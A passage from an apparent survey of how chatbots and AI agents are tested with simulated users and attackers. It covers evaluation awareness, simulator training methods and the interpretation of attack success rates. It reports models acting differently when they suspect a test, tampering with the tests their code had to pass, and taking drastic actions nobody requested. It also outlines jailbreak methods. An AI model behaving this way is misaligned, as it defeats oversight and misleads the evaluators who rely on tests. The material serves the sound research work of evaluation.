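The researchers deliberately varied only the kind of harm and the level of detail. Whether the instructions contained examples or definitions depended on which of the five original texts they came from, and those texts differ in many other ways. The evidence on examples and definitions is so much weaker than a reader might expect from 20,812 attacks. Still, a difference between 14% and 22% could reverse the ranking of two attackers given different instructions. The main patterns also reappeared when a stronger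 model rewrote the instructions and wrote the attacks.

If an attacker imitates the examples in its instructions, how often it uses each tactic partly reflects the tester's choices. GOAT's attacker, for instance, chooses from the seven techniques that Meta's researchers described. Its conversations can show which of these techniques work, but they are poor evidence of how often people would use each one.

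### How a target recognises a test

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises that it is being tested. Much of the evidence comes from Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025 and later handed to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. In Petri, an auditor model talks to the target over many turns, and another model judges the conversation. The auditor, which is not always hostile, plays the user and also invents the target's instructions, files and tool results. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) points out that inventing all this from scratch can lead to contrived events and inconsistencies that reveal the test.

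Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes cues a tester can avoid from those the scenario needs. Implausible user behaviour, contradictory tool results and obviously planted temptations are mostly avoidable. But a test of whether the refund bot resists fraud has to include a fraudster, and the attempted fraud alone may look suspicious to the target model.

To reduce avoidable cues, the tool's realism check uses another model to review each of the auditor's messages and actions before it reaches the target, and to send back any that seem implausible for rewriting. Anthropic also revised the scenarios by hand, for example by adding names and background details and making temptations subtler and later. On Claude models, the two changes together lowered the score for evaluation awareness by a median of 47%. The check alone lowered it by 37% and the revised scenarios alone by 22%.

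That score misses any suspicion that the target doesn't state. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) instead showed a model one test conversation and one real one and asked which was real. Their realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the model wrongly chose the test, so a perfect imitation would score about 50%. Ordinary Petri tests of coding agents scored 4.6%. When the auditor could use real system instructions, tool definitions and code, the score rose to 32.8%.

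How often a model mentions being tested can differ greatly from how well it identifies a test when asked. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5 very rarely mentioned being in a test. But when they asked it to compare a test conversation with a real one, it mistook the test for the real one only 1% of the time. They treat unprompted remarks as a lower bound on awareness and the comparison as close to an upper bound, since a model that can identify a test when asked may not otherwise be thinking about whether it is in one.

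How often models voice suspicion unprompted varies between studies. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite earlier audits in which some models did so 17% to 21% of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested 15 models, and for 11 of them the rate stayed below 5% in every condition. The rate averaged 2.7% when a cue about preferences appeared in the user's message and 0.9% when it appeared in a tool's output. The users in this study were not attackers, but the difference suggests that the user's side of a conversation can arouse suspicion.

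Kissane and colleagues also looked at the judge's stated reasons when it correctly identified a test. These included unrealistic user behaviour, artificial pressure, inconsistent tool results and some tests being "too clean". Using the real materials made all of these reasons less common except inconsistent tool results.

Making the simulated user convincing has been harder. Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor many real WildChat messages as inspiration for chat tests, but its opening messages became barely more realistic. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes generators that wrote individual messages that were hard to tell from real ones, but giving one to the auditor did not make long conversations more realistic. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that simulated users become easier to recognise as a conversation goes on.

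Models also mistake real attackers for testers. When Kissane and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare pairs of real conversations, it tended to pick the harmful ones as the tests. Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 also mentioned a possible test in about 1% of their replies to real harmful messages. A low realism win rate may therefore partly reflect the subject of a conversation, especially if the real conversations in the comparison are harmless.

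Recognising a test is also easy to confuse with recognising an attack. The scoring guide in *Value Leakage* (2026) says a model probably shows evaluation awareness if it suspects someone of trying to "trick" it. But a refund bot with that suspicion might be right about a real customer. When Claude pointed out manipulation in Sheoran and Hao's medical tests, it may have thought it was dealing with a manipulative patient.

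### Does recognition change what the target does?

Suspicion distorts a test only if the target is more suspicious of simulated attackers than of real ones and behaves differently when suspicious. Suppose the refund bot pays a forbidden refund in 10% of attacks when it suspects a test and 30% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 40% of simulated attacks and 10% of real ones, attacks succeed 22% of the time in simulation and 28% in reality. The error is the difference in suspicion rates multiplied by the effect of suspicion on the success rate: (0.40 − 0.10) × (10% − 30%) = −6 percentage points.

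Suspicion could also make a target behave worse. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because it realises that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. It is therefore not obvious in advance whether suspicion will make a target look safer or less safe than it is.

Some experiments show that a model's awareness of being tested can affect its behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one in which Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from saying that it was in a test. The model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios with a planted temptation. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers intervened on the model, although such an intervention may change more than the model's suspicion that it is being tested.

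*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), however, cites a study in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. Another study found that a model's skill at spotting tests is independent of whether it acts on its suspicion and of how well it can control that suspicion. How often a model mentions being tested may therefore be a poor guide to whether it behaves differently in tests.

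Making tests more realistic has not consistently revealed worse behaviour either. Kissane and colleagues measured how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated by tampering with the tests its code had to pass, and found no significant change when the realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. They warn that models might change their behaviour only when they are almost certain that they are in a test or in real use, and 32.8% is still well short of a perfect imitation. In *Petri 2.0*, most models misbehaved about as often after the realism changes. Several took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but Anthropic thinks this is probably because they overlooked the subtler temptations.

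Ahlqvist and colleagues found larger changes in behaviour, but they had also changed the tests. Their auditor revised each of its actions using the target model's advice on how to make the conversation look real. Judges then found more concerning behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and less in GPT-5.5. The revised tests were longer and more gradual, and their harmful requests were less obvious. Sonnet 4.6 had refused when the harm was explicit in the original tests, but went along with it when it was part of routine work. GPT-5.5 had scored badly in the original tests largely because it took drastic actions that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, and the revised tests no longer created the situations that had prompted those actions.

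A human attacker who hid a request inside routine work might have had the same success with Sonnet, whether or not Sonnet suspected a test. To isolate the effect of suspicion, researchers would have to keep the request the same and vary only the signs that the situation was artificial.

Recorded sessions offer one way to do that, at least for AI agents at work. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* describes LURE, a method that replays a real session and adds one request to test the agent's alignment. In the UK AI Security Institute's sabotage tests, the target also continues an earlier session, but that session is synthetic. Researchers could add the same request to a real session and a synthetic one about the same work, then compare the target's behaviour.

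*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. The frequency of such remarks isn't enough to work out how far the results were wrong. That would also require knowing how the model would have behaved without the suspicion and how often it suspects a test in real use.

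## Can simulated users and attackers be made more realistic?

Testers can make a simulated user more realistic by changing its instructions or by retraining the model that plays it. They usually improve the instructions by adding a persona or a scenario written by an expert. Retraining usually involves fine-tuning the model on real conversations, sometimes followed by training against a classifier that tries to tell real conversations from simulated ones. Most of the evidence concerns ordinary, difficult or vulnerable users, and very little concerns attackers.

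### Personas and planned turns

A persona describes the person the model should play, such as a retired teacher who distrusts chatbots and bought a kettle four months ago. It is easy to add, but it leaves most of the person's behaviour unspecified, so the model falls back on its default behaviour. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* cites a study in which models with distinct profiles still converged on a narrow range of behaviour. In its own experiments, a simulator given only a persona sounded about as human as one also given the user's earlier messages, but its replies were less similar to what the user had actually said. A persona can also introduce new errors. RealSim's task-specific personas made GPT-5.2 reveal even more personal details than before.

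Designers can add planned events to a persona. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) gives each simulated user a persona, a reason for seeking help, a hidden aim of making the chatbot fail, and objectives for particular turns. In one example, a learner asks the chatbot to choose between a design course and a programming course, and in the third turn stresses that the enrolment deadline is close. The simulator words this message to fit the conversation and responds freely between the planned turns.

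Every chatbot then faces the same difficult moments, and the user's messages still make sense. But the plan sets when the user applies pressure, so the test can't show whether a real learner would mention the deadline. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote ImpactBench's scenarios, so the personas and plans also reflect one model's portrayal of how people behave.

### Learning from real conversations

Fine-tuning can teach a model to predict the user's next message instead of the assistant's. Zhu and colleagues did this with Llama 3.3 70B, using up to 160,000 user sessions with Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot. The simulator also received a real user's profile, summaries of earlier sessions and a summary of the session it was to re-enact.

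Without fine-tuning, models played unrealistically agreeable users. The users GPT-4o simulated almost never became aggressive, and those simulated by all the untuned models agreed with the chatbot or committed to healthy changes more often than real people do. As a result, chatbots failed much less often with these simulated users than with real ones. When the simulators were fine-tuned, chatbots failed about as often as they did with real users.

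Fine-tuning also made the simulated users repetitive. In real users' sessions, 87% of two-word sequences were distinct. The figure was 78% for a simulator trained on 40,000 sessions and 73% for one trained on 160,000, probably because the extra training reinforced common phrases at the expense of rare ones.

### Training against a classifier

DIAL, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in December 2025 and later revised, is meant to restore this variety by training the fine-tuned simulator to fool a classifier. Each round of training has five steps.

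1. The simulator holds conversations with chatbots, using the profiles of real users.
2. A smaller model learns to tell these conversations from real ones. After each user message, it estimates the probability *p* that the conversation is real.
3. Software scores each simulated message by how much it changed that estimate, and selects the two messages with the lowest scores.
4. The simulator writes eight alternatives to each selected message. The software pairs the highest-scoring version with a worse one, and keeps the pair only if the better version made the conversation look more real and the worse one made it look less real.
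5. The simulator trains on these pairs, so that it becomes more likely to write messages like the better ones. The next round starts with a new classifier.

The score for the message at turn *t* is the change in the log-odds that the conversation is real:

*r*ₜ = log[*p*ₜ / (1 − *p*ₜ)] − log[*p*ₜ₋₁ / (1 − *p*ₜ₋₁)].

Suppose the classifier gives a conversation with the refund bot a 60% chance of being real. The simulated customer then thanks the bot for refusing the refund, and the estimate falls to 30%. That message scores about −1.25. An alternative message that complained about the refusal and raised the estimate to 70% would score about +0.44, so the software would keep the pair.

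Replacing the classifier each round matters because a simulator trained too long against one classifier can learn to exploit its errors instead of learning to resemble people.

Zhu and colleagues tested the simulators on 14 chatbot configurations for which they also had real conversations. The table compares an untuned Llama model with the fine-tuned simulator before and after DIAL. Surface likeness is the MAUVE score, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation is between each chatbot's failure rates with simulated users and its failure rates with real users. The last column shows how often human judges picked the real conversation from a pair.

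| Simulator | Surface likeness | Correlation with real failure rates | Judges correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, untuned | 0.121 | 0.63 | not tested |
| Fine-tuned | 0.944 | 0.53 | 67% |
| One round of DIAL | 0.963 | 0.69 | 64% |
| Two rounds | 0.984 | 0.82 | 56% |
| Three rounds | 0.974 | 0.78 | 55% |

Fine-tuning greatly changed the simulator's wording, but the correlation between simulated and real failure rates across chatbots was no higher than for the untuned model, whose messages looked little like real ones. With only 14 chatbots, the 95% interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.87 for the untuned model and from about 0 to 0.83 for the fine-tuned one, so we can't tell which model better predicts which chatbots fail most. Fine-tuning did bring the overall failure rate close to the real one, which the correlation doesn't measure.

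The rise from 0.53 to 0.82 is promising but also uncertain, since the interval for the higher figure runs from about 0.51 to 0.94. DIAL did make the mix of failures more realistic. The KL divergence between simulated and real types of failure fell from 0.67 after fine-tuning to 0.15 after three rounds. (For the untuned Llama model, it was 0.54.)

GPT-5 identified the failures in both the real and the simulated conversations, and a human reviewer agreed with only 45% of the problems it flagged in a sample of the real conversations. If GPT-5 is biased against one chatbot's style, it will probably flag that chatbot in both settings, which would raise the correlation for every simulator. This bias can't easily explain why DIAL did better than fine-tuning alone, but it makes the 0.82 correlation harder to interpret as a prediction of harm.

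The human judges were four members of the research team who knew the simulators' quirks and learned the right answer after each pair, which should have made them harder to fool than outsiders. But they saw only 100 pairs per simulator, so even the fall from 67% to 55% could be due to chance. The classifiers provide firmer evidence of improvement. After ten turns, the correlation between a classifier's verdicts and the truth was 0.80 for the fine-tuned simulator and 0.34 after three rounds of DIAL, so a classifier could still detect the simulator, but much less reliably.

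Zhu and colleagues also used a simulator to re-create a test with real users. Slingshot had trained three chatbots on simulated failures to try to make real failures rarer, but all three failed more often with the simulator after this training. With real users, one chatbot's failure rate rose from 2.71% to 3.56%. The second chatbot's rate rose slightly and the third's fell slightly, but both changes were small enough to be due to chance. The paper says the simulated and real changes went in the same direction for all three chatbots, but for the third they went in opposite directions. The simulator in this test had only been fine-tuned, so the results provide no evidence about DIAL.

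Six of the paper's eight authors worked at Slingshot, which had an interest in showing that its testing method works. The code is public, but the conversations are private because they are sensitive, so outsiders can't repeat the main test.

### Staying on task and sounding human

A simulated user can sound natural and still forget why it started the conversation. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, found that fine-tuned simulators often wandered off or left before explaining what they wanted, while ordinary assistants with instructions to act as users stayed on task but sounded artificial. Their model UserLM-2.0, released in October 2026, learns from a reward that covers both problems:

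reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination).

Quality is 0 if the simulator copies out its task, repeats an earlier message or starts acting as the assistant, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the task's details that the user conveys. Naturalness is 1 if the conversation fools a classifier and 0 otherwise. Termination is a small bonus for ending the conversation after conveying all the details, or a small penalty for ending it sooner. The researchers retrained the classifier every 25 steps.

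In the evaluation of UserLM-2.0, a conversation counted as valid if it conveyed at least 80% of the task, met a quality condition, ended properly and was classified as human by at least one of three detectors. 46.2% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator and 80.2% for real conversations. On the most complicated tasks, about 13% of the simulated conversations were valid, compared with 82% of the real ones.

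Fooling only one detector is a lenient test. A detector trained specifically on UserLM-2.0 gave its conversations an average 9.4% chance of being real. The version that had only been fine-tuned averaged 25.3% with a detector trained specifically on that version. By this stricter measure, the reward training made the simulator easier to recognise. The training's clearest benefit was keeping the simulator on task.

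The choice of naturalness reward made a large difference. Conversations from UserLM-2.0 fooled at least one detector 71.8% of the time, compared with 42.0% for a version trained without a naturalness reward. A version trained against a classifier that the researchers never updated did so only 11.3% of the time. It had learned to produce a narrow range of message lengths and turn counts that reliably fooled that classifier. Two versions that used a language model to judge naturalness also did worse than the version without the reward, at 14.0% and 24.5%.

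*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, from June 2026, nevertheless reports good results with a fixed language model as the judge. The judge is given a user's earlier messages and two replies to the same conversation, one real and one simulated. It outputs a score *s* from 1 (the real reply is clearly the person's) to 7 (the simulated one is). The reward is (min(*s*, 5) − 1) / 6, so scores above 5 don't increase the reward. The researchers added this cap because their early simulators had learned to write replies that the judge rated as more human than the real ones.

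Next, 360 people tried to pick the real reply. In chats, they chose the simulated reply 57% of the time, compared with 49% for a simulator that was only fine-tuned. On Reddit threads, the figures were 50% and 41%. People would choose a perfect imitation 50% of the time, so the simulator in the chat test may have learned to match people's idea of how a chatbot user writes slightly better than actual users do.

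The two papers don't necessarily contradict each other about language model judges, because a simulator could pass one paper's test and fail the other's. Gul and colleagues used trained detectors to judge whole conversations, while the Turing study had people and another language model judge single replies.

Neither these two papers nor the DIAL paper measures response sensitivity. UserLM-2.0's classifier could not have rewarded it directly, because the classifier is given only the user's messages. It could not detect, for example, that a customer had thanked the refund bot for a refusal. Gul and colleagues left out the assistant's messages because differences between assistants' writing styles made the simulated conversations too easy to spot. The termination penalty also discourages the simulator from leaving before it has explained everything, even though many real users leave before then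 when they are refused.

### Difficult users who remain plausible

Some testers want simulated users to cause more trouble than the average customer without becoming absurd. A simulator could easily make an airline's booking agent fail by contradicting itself or never giving a destination, but that failure would be the simulator's fault. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, published in October 2026, describes StressSim, a system that searches for difficult user behaviour and rejects conversations like that.

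StressSim separates what the simulated user wants from how the user behaves. One component tracks the user's goals, another plans the next move and a third writes the message. Only the planner's instructions change during the search. A language model rewrites the most successful ones, using records of where the agent failed, and the software tries the new versions on the same task. Each task gets 20 trial conversations.

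A conversation is valid only if the user conveys all the information the agent needs and passes five checks. The user must sound natural, be consistent, allow the conversation to progress, avoid excessive repetition and genuinely pursue the goal. The score to maximise is

score = −(share of the task completed) − 5 × (1 if the conversation is invalid, 0 if it is valid).

Valid conversations therefore score between −1 and 0, and invalid ones score −5 or less. Even a valid conversation in which the agent completes everything scores higher than an invalid one in which it completes nothing, so breaking the rules doesn't help the search.

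In simulated retail tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 48.0% of the time with a standard simulated customer and 33.2% with one that StressSim had optimised against it. The chance of succeeding four times in a row fell from 29.6% to 11.2%. A common tactic was to withhold a detail or a second request until a certain point in the conversation, which real customers might well do without meaning harm.

Each of these users is plausible, but the search makes them unrepresentative as a group. Instructions optimised against Gemini 3.8 Flash had no measurable effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, so StressSim had found behaviour that suited one agent's weaknesses. Real customers don't choose their habits that way. StressSim is best understood as a worst-case test limited to believable users, and its failure rates don't estimate the rate a shop should expect.

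The checks also rely on assumptions about how people behave. Gul and colleagues found that a third of real users' messages only repeated information they had already given, so a strict rule against repetition could exclude realistic customers. StressSim's users are deliberately not malicious, and adapting the system to simulate attackers would require different checks. For example, a real attacker may keep demanding the same forbidden refund in the same words, which a rule against repetition would reject.

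### Vulnerable users and what experts can confirm

A chatbot can harm a user who isn't trying to make it misbehave. To test for this, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues built SIM-VAIL, which they first released in February 2026 and describe in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026). Three psychiatrists wrote 30 user profiles by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might seek, such as reassurance or approval for a risky plan. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each user three times with each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations of up to ten turns.

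Models often refuse to play attackers, but Claude followed all 30 profiles without refusing. This is probably partly because the profiles forbid asking directly for instructions on self-harm, violence or crime.

Twenty-seven doctors rated how realistic the simulated users' messages were. Of 488 ratings, 44% were "reads as genuine", 36% were "broadly plausible" and 1% were "clearly artificial". The doctors saw one message and one reply at a time, so they could not notice a user who repeated the same phrase in every turn or changed character halfway through the conversation. Only ten of the doctors gave a specialty, and none of those ten was a psychiatrist.

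The simulated users also had instructions to steer the chatbot towards a safety failure. The wording of their messages strongly affected its replies. The researchers took user messages that came just before harmful replies, made them less provocative, and had the chatbot answer again. The new replies were less harmful than its answers to the original wording. A simulator that applies slightly too much pressure could therefore produce many failures that real patients would not.

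Weilnhammer and colleagues state that their profiles are not calibrated to real patients, and they interpret the results as a "risk floor", or minimum. Real patients will present problems that 30 profiles don't cover, so the results do understate the range of failures. But they may overstate the failure rates, because real patients rarely set out to make a chatbot fail and could experience harm less often than the simulated ones. One of the lead researchers works for Microsoft, which funded the doctors' ratings. Microsoft's own chatbot, Copilot, was not among those tested.

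For *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (November 2026) asked clinicians to help write the scenarios and choose the simulator. The test simulates teenagers aged 13 to 17 who discuss subjects such as self-harm, medication and loneliness with a chatbot. Twelve clinicians contributed, and a second clinician reviewed each of the 106 scenarios for realistic wording and risk.

The researchers narrowed seven candidate simulators down to two. Four clinicians then rated ten conversations without knowing which model had played the teenager. GPT-5.6 Terra received seven ratings of "very realistic" and five of "mostly realistic". GPT-5.4 Mini received four ratings of "very realistic", seven of "mostly realistic" and one of "mixed". The researchers chose Terra, which was reasonable because they needed to pick one, but a difference this large in "very realistic" ratings would arise by chance about 40%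 of the time. Both models seemed believable to the clinicians, and the ratings don't show which was better.

Clinicians can catch a symptom that doesn't fit a diagnosis, a phrase no 14-year-old would use, or a disclosure that comes too easily. Their approval of a simulated conversation is good evidence that it could happen, but says little about how often it does. They may also be wrong about how patients talk to a chatbot, since they mostly know how patients talk to clinicians. Mock and colleagues acknowledge that no teenagers checked the messages. Even unanimous approval from clinicians would not show that the simulated teenagers are as varied as real ones, or that chatbots that fail with them will also fail with real teenagers.

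SAFE-Teen's design avoids some of these problems by testing several reactions to the same reply. When a chatbot sets a limit, the software copies the conversation and has the simulated teenager accept the limit in one copy, ask again in different words in another and push back emotionally in a third. When the chatbots had no special instructions, pushback raised the failure rate for mental health diagnoses by 11.8 percentage points. This result holds however often real teenagers push back, as long as the simulated pushback is believable. Estimating how many teenagers receive a diagnosis they shouldn't would require knowing how often they push back, which clinicians can't tell from a transcript.

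### Why attackers are harder

Training a realistic attacker requires records of real attacks, and researchers have few that are both public and typical. Gul and colleagues started from WildChat but used only the part without toxic content and removed every conversation with a single user message. These choices make sense for simulating someone who wants help with a long task, but they exclude many hostile users and everyone who left after the first reply, including people who left because of a refusal.

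The source of the training conversations may be a bigger obstacle than their number. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned their simulator on 10,000 sessions, its surface likeness was 0.936, almost as high as with 160,000. Anthropic's 2022 study might therefore contain enough attacks to train a simulator, but that simulator would behave like a paid crowdworker. Similarly, one trained on records from a hacking contest would behave like a contestant.

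A classifier can't correct this kind of selection, because it treats whatever is in the real data as realistic. If the data contain only attackers who persisted, training against the classifier will teach the simulator to persist. An expert panel has a similar limitation, because professional red-teamers know mainly how other professionals attack, and a shop's fraud investigators know mainly about the customers they caught.

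Consent and privacy make better data hard to obtain. The people whose sessions trained DIAL had agreed to research use, but someone planning a fraud is unlikely to agree to that. Companies hold logs of attacks on their own systems, but Gul and colleagues warn that a simulator fine-tuned on user data may repeat private information. The logs also don't show which users were lying, so a company would have to check its other records before using a conversation as an example of an attack.

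A realistic attacker model could also be misused. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* warns that a simulator trained to resemble a particular person is well suited to impersonation and could help criminals commit fraud on a large scale. Zhu and colleagues say someone could use simulated patients to train chatbots that manipulate vulnerable people or keep them talking longer than is good for them.

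The danger depends on which attackers the model imitates. A criminal could get a lot of help from a faithful copy of an experienced fraudster, but almost none from a copy of a customer who gives up after one refusal. Mock and colleagues withhold SAFE-Teen's full scenarios and transcripts, partly because some involve requests for suicide methods. Developers who build a convincing simulation of skilled attackers may have similar reasons to keep it private, but outside researchers then couldn't check how realistic it is.

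## What can be concluded from a simulated attack success rate?

A success rate from an unrealistic attacker can still support some conclusions, but the reader has to know what it estimates. Suppose a kettle shop's refund bot failed in 20% of simulated attacks. The bot might fail about as often with real dishonest customers. But the figure might also apply only to the attack program used in the test, or be too high because the judge counts every polite reply as a failure.

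### When can we compare two success rates?

Chouldechova and colleagues use an analogy from medicine. In an imagined trial, 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the old one. Doctors who conclude that the new treatment is better are using the two percentages to estimate survival in a wider population that includes future patients. If the 65% had been measured after two years and the 40% after three, the comparison would mean little, no matter how many patients took part.

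Attack success rates are estimates too, and Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing them. The underlying quantities must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity). A tester defines the quantity by stating what counts as success, which goals attackers pursue and the conditions of the attack. For the refund bot, the quantity could be the chance that a customer with an expired order gets a refund within five turns of a single chat. A test that gives a professional attacker ten chats estimates a different quantity.

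Poorly chosen test requests can make a comparison of attack success rates invalid. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods on 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, and reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for political requests. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political requests against the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. One clearly broke it, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Many only asked whether the model could do something, such as write campaign material, so a model could be counted as jailbroken just for answering yes.

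Comparisons between kinds of harm have a similar problem, because the requests about hate speech may be easier to fulfil than those about crime. Chouldechova and colleagues make an exception for requests drawn from real use, since the rates then measure how often a deployed system complies with the harmful requests it receives. Rates also depend on who the attackers are, so if one developer tests with novices and another with experts, the difference between their rates is weak evidence of which system is safer.

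The number of attempts allowed can also change which system looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues tested two Llama 2 models at 49 settings that control how the model chooses its words. At most settings, a single reply to a harmful request succeeded about 20% of the time. But the chance that at least one of 49 replies succeeded varied widely. It was higher when the settings made replies more random, because more requests then had a small chance of working instead of none.

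Finally, the judge makes mistakes. If a share *α* of attacks truly succeeds, and the judge recognises a share *t* of the successes and wrongly flags a share *f* of the failures, the expected success rate is

*tα* + *f*(1 − *α*).

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time about each. If the judge detects 76% of successful attacks on the first system and wrongly counts 16% of failed ones as successes, but does so for 90% and 30% on the second, the expected measured success rates are 46% and 60%. In practice, the choice of judge can reverse a ranking. In results from Andriushchenko and colleagues, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

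Running the same test on both systems doesn't remove these errors, and it isn't always necessary. To compare toxic speech in English and French, a tester needs one definition of toxicity but different test materials. Similarly, a comparison can use live attackers, which write different messages to each target, as long as the judge is equally accurate for both.

### What counts as harm?

Many researchers never say what they mean by a harmful reply. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Only five had a definition of harm of their own, and 23 had none. In most of the rest, the researchers took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the judge model.

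The researchers then had eight automated judges from those papers score the same 1,040 replies, which came from GCG attacks on two small Llama models (520 requests each). Depending on the judge, the success rate against a single model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The table shows the two judges that disagreed most about which model was weaker, and labels that one of the researchers assigned by hand.

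| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successes that the human had found against Llama 3, and 14 of those involved misinformation, such as fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama 3 replies that the human had not counted as successes, but nearly all were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. The gap between the two models could be due to chance when measured with the HarmBench classifier, but probably isn't when measured with OpenAI Moderation.

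Not all the disagreements between judges were mistakes. When an attack asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demanded a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged it for violence, while two others treated it as parody. Wan and colleagues separate compliance (whether the model did what the request asked) from consequence (whether the result could cause harm). For example, a refund bot that falsely announces a refund has arguably complied, but the shop has lost nothing.

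The attack success rate also depends on the scoring threshold. When one judge rated replies from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3% if only a 5 did.

Still, all eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies. Another attack, which disables refusals by altering the model's internals, was also far more successful than GCG according to every judge. So a very large difference in success rate can remain when the judge changes, but a difference of a few points may not. The human labels are only a reference point, because they come from one person who could not check every claim in the replies.

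Success rates can differ far more between judges when an attack produces strange replies. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong. Its success rate was 96.0% when the judge only checked for refusal phrases, and 2.7% when the judge was a language model that also rated how specific and convincing the replies were. Of 50 replies checked from one target, 31 just translated the request back into English.

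### One bot, several success rates

Even with perfect judges and identical budgets, the success rate depends on who attacks. In an invented example, casual attackers make 90% of the attempts to cheat the refund bot, persistent attackers make 9% and experts make 1%. They succeed 1%, 10% and 60% of the time. The success rate across all attempts is

0.90 × 1% + 0.09 × 10% + 0.01 × 60% = 2.4%.

The table compares this bot (A) with a second bot (B) that casual attackers find slightly easier to cheat and experts find much harder.

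| | Share of attempts | Success against bot A | Success against bot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual attackers | 90% | 1% | 2% |
| Persistent attackers | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| Experts | 1% | 60% | 30% |
| All attempts, in these shares | | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| Equal mix of the three types | | 23.7% | 14.0% |

The 2.4% is the share of attempts to cheat bot A that succeed in use. It doesn't measure how common such attempts are. If one conversation in a thousand is an attempt, the shop will pay about 24 forbidden refunds per million conversations.

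The 60% is how often an expert succeeds in one attempt. This rate matters if the shop fears a professional fraudster, or if a single success would be disastrous. Experts make only 1% of the attempts but account for a quarter of the successes.

The 23.7% is an average over three types of attacker, which the tester weights equally. It would describe real use only if the three types were equally common there. An equal mix is still a sensible test design because it gives 100 conversations of each type in a test of 300, whereas realistic proportions would give only about three with experts. The tester can then publish all three rates and weight them by how common each type is in real use.

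Which bot looks safer also depends on this choice. Bot B does better against experts and in the equal mix, but bot A has a lower attack success rate across all attempts.

It is hard to know what share of attempts each type of attacker makes. If experts made 3% of the attempts and casual attackers 88%, bot A's overall rate would rise from 2.4% to about 3.6%, and the shop couldn't tell which case applies from any available records of human attackers. Judge errors also distort low rates the most, proportionally. With a judge that catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 2% of failures, the shop would measure the true 2.4% as about 4.1% and the experts' 60% as about 55%.

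An average can also hide failures in a small but important group. According to The Decoder, OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania. If the chatbot failed all of them, the failure rate across all users would rise by at most 0.07 percentage points, so such a group needs to be tested and reported separately.

### What one success shows, and what no successes show

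One verified success shows that a failure is possible, however artificial the attacker was, because the bot did pay. Chouldechova and colleagues call this kind of red teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticisms, because it is meant to find examples of bad behaviour, not to estimate how common they are.

A simulated attack should count as a success only if it achieves its goal. *GreyZone* (2026), a study of attacks on applications built around AI agents, describes an attack tool that used an application's diagnostic messages to refine its request for a secret credential. The attack adapted and seemed to be making progress, but it did not count as a success because the credential never appeared in a reply. In a banking scenario, only a completed transaction counted. A judge that rewarded cooperative replies might have recorded successes in both cases.

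A test with no successful attacks shows only that this attacker failed within this budget. If an attacker fails in all of *n* independent conversations, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is about 3/*n*, or 1% for 300 conversations. But that limit applies only to the same attacker, goals and budget. A tester who ran 100 conversations with casual attackers against bot A would see no successes about 37% of the time, even though experts cheat the same bot in most of their attempts.

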